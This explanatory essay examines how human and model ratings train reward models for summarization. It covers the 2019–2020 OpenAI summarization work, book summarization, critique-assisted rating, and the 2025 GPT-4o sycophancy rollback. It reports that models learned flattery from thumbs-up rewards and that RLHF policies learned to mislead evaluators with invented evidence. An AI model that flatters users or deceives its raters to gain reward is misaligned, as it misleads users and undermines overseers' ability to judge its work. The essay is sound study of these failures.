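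Usage is also a questionable measure of quality, because a summary that leaves out the main point might keep a reader in the conversation longer than one that states it.

### Replacing the raters

Few developers outside large companies can afford new human ratings every round. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe collecting them as usually infeasible for open-source groups, so they trained a preference model on public collections of comparisons and used its judgments in place of human ratings. The policy produces new replies each round, but the preference model learned from older replies by other systems, so rating more new replies does not correct its errors.

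A simpler approach is to download a finished reward model and keep it frozen. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took this approach and used no new human ratings. The developers trained the policy against a public reward model with 8 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty for long replies from its score. They took their prompts from the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 work, but did not use the dataset's human preferences for this training. They chose reinforcement learning partly because the reward model then scores the policy's own replies rather than a fixed set of old ones.

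Nie and colleagues rejected the alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), except for small, urgent corrections to safety and style. DPO has no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. In its basic form, the comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes, so DPO also has a problem with outdated data. Nie and colleagues had also tried an online form, in which the reward model ranks new replies from the policy during training, but switched to a variant of GRPO after it did slightly better in a test with users.

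Batched training freezes the reward model during a run, but the model can be updated between runs. This explains two descriptions of current practice that can seem to conflict. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) presents the reward model as fixed during policy training, which gives the policy a stable target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes developers as continually updating their reward models and preference data.

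Developers can also use a general language model in place of the raters. They give it a request, two replies and instructions for judging them, and it picks one. They can train a reward model on its picks, or have it score replies and use the scores directly as the reward. Some developers give the language model a rubric, a list of what a good reply to that request should contain. For a summary of the beach post, the rubric might require the first date and the request for tips, and forbid details that the post doesn't mention.

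Such ratings are cheap enough to collect on every new policy, so they could nearly eliminate the gap between a reward model and its rater. But the rater is now a model with its own errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained policy may inherit the rater's biases. A language model that provides the reward directly is also a kind of frozen reward model, and a policy can learn to exploit it in the same way.

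How well a language model can replace human raters depends on the model and the task. In Meta's 2023 tests, GPT-4 predicted raters' choices on helpfulness 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the reward model that Meta had trained on its own raters' comparisons. GPT-4 had no such training, and current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of how well today's models would do.

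In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models and a group of human raters compared a trained policy with its starting model. Both the models and the people judged the trained policy better, but they differed on how often the improvement was noticeable.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
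| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

Excluding ties, the trained policy won 83% of the models' verdicts and 85% of the people's. The models differed from people mainly by choosing a winner in many pairs that people found equally good. A reward model trained on those extra choices would learn distinctions that matter little to people, and a policy could then optimize for them. The evaluation was small and its human raters were not experts, so it doesn't show whether the models or the people judged the replies more accurately.

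### Thumbs up as a reward

User reactions to a product are another cheap source of ratings. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs up, but decided against using the predictions as a reinforcement learning reward. Users often gave no thumbs up when the assistant asked a useful clarifying question and gave one after the final answer, so the models favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the models learned to favor flattery. The developers used the predictions only to help choose examples for the policy to imitate.

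On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

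Adding a reward can have this effect even if the main reward model stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a summary of an argument with a friend. The main reward model gives a fair summary 2 points and one that takes the user's side 1 point, while a model of thumbs-up ratings gives the fair summary 0.5 points and the other 2. If the main score counts for 80% of the total, the fair summary wins by 1.7 to 1.2. If each score counts for half, the other summary wins by 1.5 to 1.25, and the policy learns to take the user's side.

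OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Results on the standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had turned into a reward. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will therefore tend to do well in these trials.

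Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

Retraining the thumbs-up model on the new replies would probably not have helped, because users who reward flattery would have rewarded it again. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published training runs with and without the thumbs-up reward, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

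Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let some users try new models early in exchange for direct feedback. It would also give more weight to experts who spend time talking with a model before release. Problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability can now stop a release even when measured results and users' ratings look good.

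## Where human ratings miss the quality of a summary

Retraining brings a reward model closer to its raters' judgments, so it can't help where those judgments differ from what the developers want. In the clearest example from summarization, in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues kept retraining their reward models during each run, but their policies still mostly copied from the source text.

### Policies that learned to copy

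The policies trained with 60,000 online ratings copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/DM. One news article was about Solar Impulse 2, a plane that was flying around the world without fuel when bad weather stranded it in China. The policy's summary was copied from the article and covered the plane, the weather, and an overnight stop that had turned into two and a half weeks.

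Raters preferred the policies' summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/DM. But even after 20 successive reward models, the policies lost to lead-3, which copies a text's first three sentences and needs no training. Raters preferred lead-3 by 55% to 45% on TL;DR and 60% to 40% on CNN/DM.

The policies varied what they copied. For all Reddit posts, 28% of the summaries began with the post's first three words. For posts that open with a word like "hi" or "okay", only 0.2% of the summaries did. The researchers don't take this as evidence that the reward model had learned what matters in a post, because the starting model skipped such openings too.

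The researchers offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalize information that wasn't in the text, but not to penalize copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset themselves, 26 of the copying policy's summaries were accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/DM. They also trained policies starting from a supervised baseline instead of GPT-2. These policies copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/DM, but only 11 and 20 of their 30 summaries, respectively, were accurate. Their summaries often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. Raters preferred the copying policies to the supervised-baseline ones 80% of the time on TL;DR and 74% on CNN/DM.

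If this is the full explanation, the ratings worked more or less as intended. GPT-2 sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so training made it copy more.

The other explanation is that raters used copying as a shortcut. A rater can get through many questions quickly by mainly checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the text. Quality control was weak under the online schedule, and the researchers failed to notice. They thought accuracy alone couldn't explain why raters so strongly preferred both lead-3 and the policy to summaries written by people.

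The evidence for the shortcut is stronger on TL;DR than on news. OpenAI's more carefully trained raters of 2020 also scored lead-3 above the news references, and the researchers who reread the most lopsided cases thought the raters had good reasons. But the same raters judged simple copying to be poor on TL;DR. The paper reports no direct test of the shortcut, such as showing the 2019 raters accurate paraphrases next to copied sentences that missed the point of the post.

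Agreement rates also suggest a problem with the ratings. Two of the researchers answered 100 questions that five raters had already answered. Answering each one meant choosing the best of four outputs from the starting model, so guessing would produce 25% agreement.

| Who agreed on the best of four | TL;DR summaries | Cheerful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 62% |
| Two raters | 46% | 38% |
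| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 44% |

If the raters had used the researchers' standard but applied it less carefully, they should have agreed more often with the researchers than with each other. This happened with the cheerful continuations. On TL;DR, the raters agreed more often with each other, as one would expect if they shared a standard of their own. The 8-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so this is weak evidence.

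Scale AI screened freelancers by comparing them mainly with trusted raters and only occasionally with the researchers. If the trusted raters favored copying, the screening would have removed freelancers who didn't, which could have strengthened the preference for copying.

### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix this in 2020. They used their own judgment as the standard for a good summary, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They first judged many pairs of summaries, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters, and wrote instructions based on what they had learned.

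New raters went through paid training. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could compare raters. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, and some discussed their disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

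Raters were paid by the hour, not per comparison, so they had less reason to rush and take the copying shortcut. They also had to read each summary before seeing the post and write down what they thought it meant, which they could not do by matching sentences against the post. This step exposes vague phrases that someone who already knows the story would fill in without noticing.

On pairs of summaries by the smaller supervised baseline, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures look far better than those from 2019, but guessing gets 50% with two summaries and only 25% with four. A fairer comparison subtracts the guessing rate and divides by the most that anyone could gain over guessing:

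> agreement above chance = (agreement − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

| Who agreed | TL;DR, 2019 | TL;DR, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |
| Two raters | 28% | 37% |
| A researcher and a rater | 17% | 54% |

By this measure, the researchers were about as consistent as before, while their agreement with the raters had tripled. Raters now also agreed more with researchers than with each other, which is consistent with both groups applying the same standard with some random error. The adjustment is crude because different models wrote the summaries, and choosing among four summaries is a different task from choosing between two.

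Agreement on the full training data was lower. The researchers estimate that raters agreed with them 73% of the time on average, from about 65% for the weakest raters and hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters and easiest pairs. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. After discussing pairs with each other, researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from people noticing different things, although discussion can also lead someone to abandon a good answer.

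The 2020 policies did not learn simply to copy from the posts. The researchers measured the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appear, in the same order, in the post. This share was 46% for the larger policy and 53% for the smaller one, compared with 49% for each policy's supervised baseline. Better ratings may not be the only reason. The 2020 policies started from supervised baselines, and the 2019 policy that started the same way also copied few whole sentences on TL;DR.

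High agreement between raters and researchers shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, which could still be wrong. The researchers taught the raters, and selected and kept them partly for their agreement, so any blind spot the researchers had would go unnoticed. Stiennon and colleagues thought the standard for summaries was fairly straightforward, but for tasks where people disagree about what is good, they recommended that members of the affected groups help define it and work as raters.

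### When accuracy and coverage conflict

Even careful raters still disagree about some summaries. Seven raters compared two summaries of the post about the wedding dress. One is accurate but mentions only the woman's fear of crying, and the other covers both of her problems but misreports the first. Four of the seven chose the second summary.

The instructions don't determine which summary raters should prefer. They list six qualities, with more weight for those near the top. "Essence" comes first and accuracy third, after clarity, which favors the fuller summary. But the instructions also state that there are no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another. On the separate 1-to-7 scale for accuracy, a summary with any claim that isn't in the post can score at most 5. The researchers picked this example from ten disputed pairs because it shows the conflict clearly, so most disagreements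 are probably less clear-cut.

A reward model fitted to these seven ratings would score the inaccurate summary higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29 points. A policy would then get a slightly higher reward for covering an extra problem, even when it gets the first one wrong. Seven hundred ratings would give a more precise estimate of the difference, but they wouldn't determine whether accuracy should come first. Developers have to decide that, then write it into the instructions or collect separate ratings for accuracy.

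### Books that raters haven't read

The Reddit posts were at most 512 tokens long, so a rater could read the whole text before judging. This is rarely practical with a novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it.

The researchers therefore used a program to split each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and a GPT-3 model summarized each passage in up to 128 tokens. The same model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and so on until one summary was left, usually after four levels. At each level, the model also received earlier summaries from that level as context. Raters compared pairs of summaries at every level, and the researchers trained reward models and policies on these comparisons over many rounds.

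Raters compared each summary only with its direct input, which made comparisons quick. Above the lowest level, that input is a set of machine-written summaries. At any level, a summary can be faithful to its input but wrong about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model wrote that he was asking to marry her, but the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. A rater who sees only the passage can't know that the summary is wrong, and a rater one level up would expect the next summary to repeat the error.

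Small errors can also add up. If each level of summarizing leaves 90% of the claims correct, raters at every level would see good work, but after four levels only about 66% of the claims would still be true of the book.

Two raters read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' and each other's. More than 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. The model's book summaries also scored well below the summaries that raters had judged at each separate level.

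In one summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a character called Mo dies in a crash and later watches her mother at a wedding. In the book, the narrator, Finn, dies and watches her family as a ghost. The summary scored 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy. Raters reported that the model often confused characters and missed the essence of a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president.

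Poor inputs also made the ratings less reliable. Raters agreed less often when they found the summaries they worked from incoherent. This may be one reason why training on all levels was no better than training on only the first part of each book. The last large model was worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain why, though they mention noisy comparisons, a possible bug and chance differences between runs.

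The researchers considered letting raters consult the original text when the input was confusing, which they thought might have reduced the accumulated errors. They decided against it because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have made the raters' task harder. Current models can read far longer texts than those of 2021, but a rater still needs 12 hours to read a novel.

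The project did correct one bias among raters, a preference for longer summaries. Many of them had worked on the Reddit summaries, where longer ones tended to win. The new instructions told them to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and to ask which one had used its budget better. After that, length had no significant effect on ratings. Developers who know about a bias that raters share can therefore remove it by changing the instructions, whereas more retraining under the old instructions would not have removed this one.

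Wu and colleagues also compared training on ratings with training on good human summaries, which had been too expensive to do in 2020. The same raters wrote summaries and made comparisons for passages from the beginnings of books. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a supervised model trained on 10,000 summaries. With 10,000 of each, the policy was clearly better than a supervised model trained on 20,000 summaries. Making a comparison also took about a third as long as writing a summary. So for texts short enough to read, ratings were worth collecting even when good reference summaries were available.

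### Critiques that help raters find flaws

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two raters may disagree about which of two flawed summaries is worse, but still agree that the flaw each of them pointed out is real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to describe such flaws for the raters.

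The summaries in this project answered a question about one aspect of a text. For example, one story praises a king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". One summary answered a question about the setting by placing the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game. The models learned to write critiques by imitating human-written ones, without reinforcement learning.

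The main experiment used passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. For each question, the researchers collected a machine summary, an honest human summary, and a human summary with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters listed as many flaws as they could find and then scored the summary from 1 to 7. Half of the raters also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
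|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Machine summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average score of machine summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Share of raters' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first row is the most important for reward models because it covers known flaws. Without help, raters missed nearly three quarters of them, even though they were looking for flaws and had no time limit. They were told to read no more of the text than they needed, so they might have found some of the missed flaws by reading more thoroughly. People who only have to choose between two summaries may well miss more.

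The last row addresses whether raters were just accepting whatever the model suggested. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid, and the share hardly fell. But raters edited only about 15% of the critiques they used. If a model consistently missed one kind of error or wrongly flagged another, raters would probably do the same.

Even with help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Most of the additional criticisms were minor ones about missing content, and fewer were about accuracy. The model's critiques were clearly less helpful than those written by people. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the researchers saw no sign that the models were getting closer to describing every flaw they could detect. When they asked a model only whether a summary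 had a flaw, it often did better than its written critiques would suggest.

The experiment did not use the ratings to train reward models. A natural next step would be to train one reward model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then have people with plenty of time judge the resulting policies. The researchers had first tried giving critiques to raters who were comparing two answers, the kind of rating that reward models need, but found this harder to work with.

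### Wrong answers that convince raters

A policy can learn to produce more of the flaws that raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on question answering and programming, where they could check answers without relying on the raters.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate human arguments, then used PPO to train one policy with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests. This imitated the raters,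 who usually tried only two or three simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers to the questions and 10 students to judge the programs. These evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after PPO training.

| | Questions, specialized reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
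|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people judged the output correct | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The policies' answers hardly became more accurate, so people were approving more of them without good reason. With the specialized reward model, people's judgments became less accurate than random guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the answers before training with the specialized reward model and 65.1% afterwards. With the general reward model, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

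Human judges reported that the trained policies supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programs the policies wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. The researchers had not asked for these behaviors, which resulted from rewarding answers that looked right.

Another round of ratings by the same people under the same conditions wouldn't have helped, because they would have approved about two thirds of those wrong answers again.

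The time limit probably explains much of the result. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, so reading it in three minutes would take more than 1,200 words per minute, several times the normal speed. People had to rely on the argument because they couldn't check the passage. Raters who judged summaries of short Reddit posts could check them much more easily, and the experiment doesn't show that policies trained on their ratings learned to mislead them. The experiment is more relevant to summaries of long reports or books, where raters also have to trust what they can't check. The models were small by today's standards, and a larger one might have improved its answers instead, or might have argued for wrong ones more convincingly.

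### Errors in recent models' summaries

Summaries by recent models are much better than those from 2019, but they still contain errors. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families. They list fabricated passages in the models' summaries, with the type of error and the correct information for each.

News summaries appear to be a relatively easy case. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by checking summaries sentence by sentence. GPT-5.5 rewrote each summary as a list of sentences that make sense on their own, then labeled each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or neither. To check these labels, people labeled 880 sentences from 90 summaries, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

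The human labels have some noise too. Two people independently labeled 269 of the sentences and agreed on 87% of them. Their agreement above chance was 67%. In the comparison of 2019 and 2020, essentially the same calculation gave only 37% for two raters choosing between whole summaries. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that people judge one sentence more consistently than a whole summary, because they don't have to weigh accuracy against anything else. The two labelers then settled their disagreements, and one of them labeled the remaining 611 sentences alone.

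Checking the sentences in a summary can't show what the summary leaves out. The summary that mentions only the bride's fear of crying would get a perfect score. A reward based only on these checks would favor short, safe summaries, much as the 2019 instructions favored copied sentences. Developers would still need people to judge whether a summary covers what matters.

Models invent facts even without training on human ratings, so errors in recent models' summaries are not in themselves evidence that such training caused them. The supervised baseline of 2019 had learned only from reference summaries, and the researchers found just 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries accurate.
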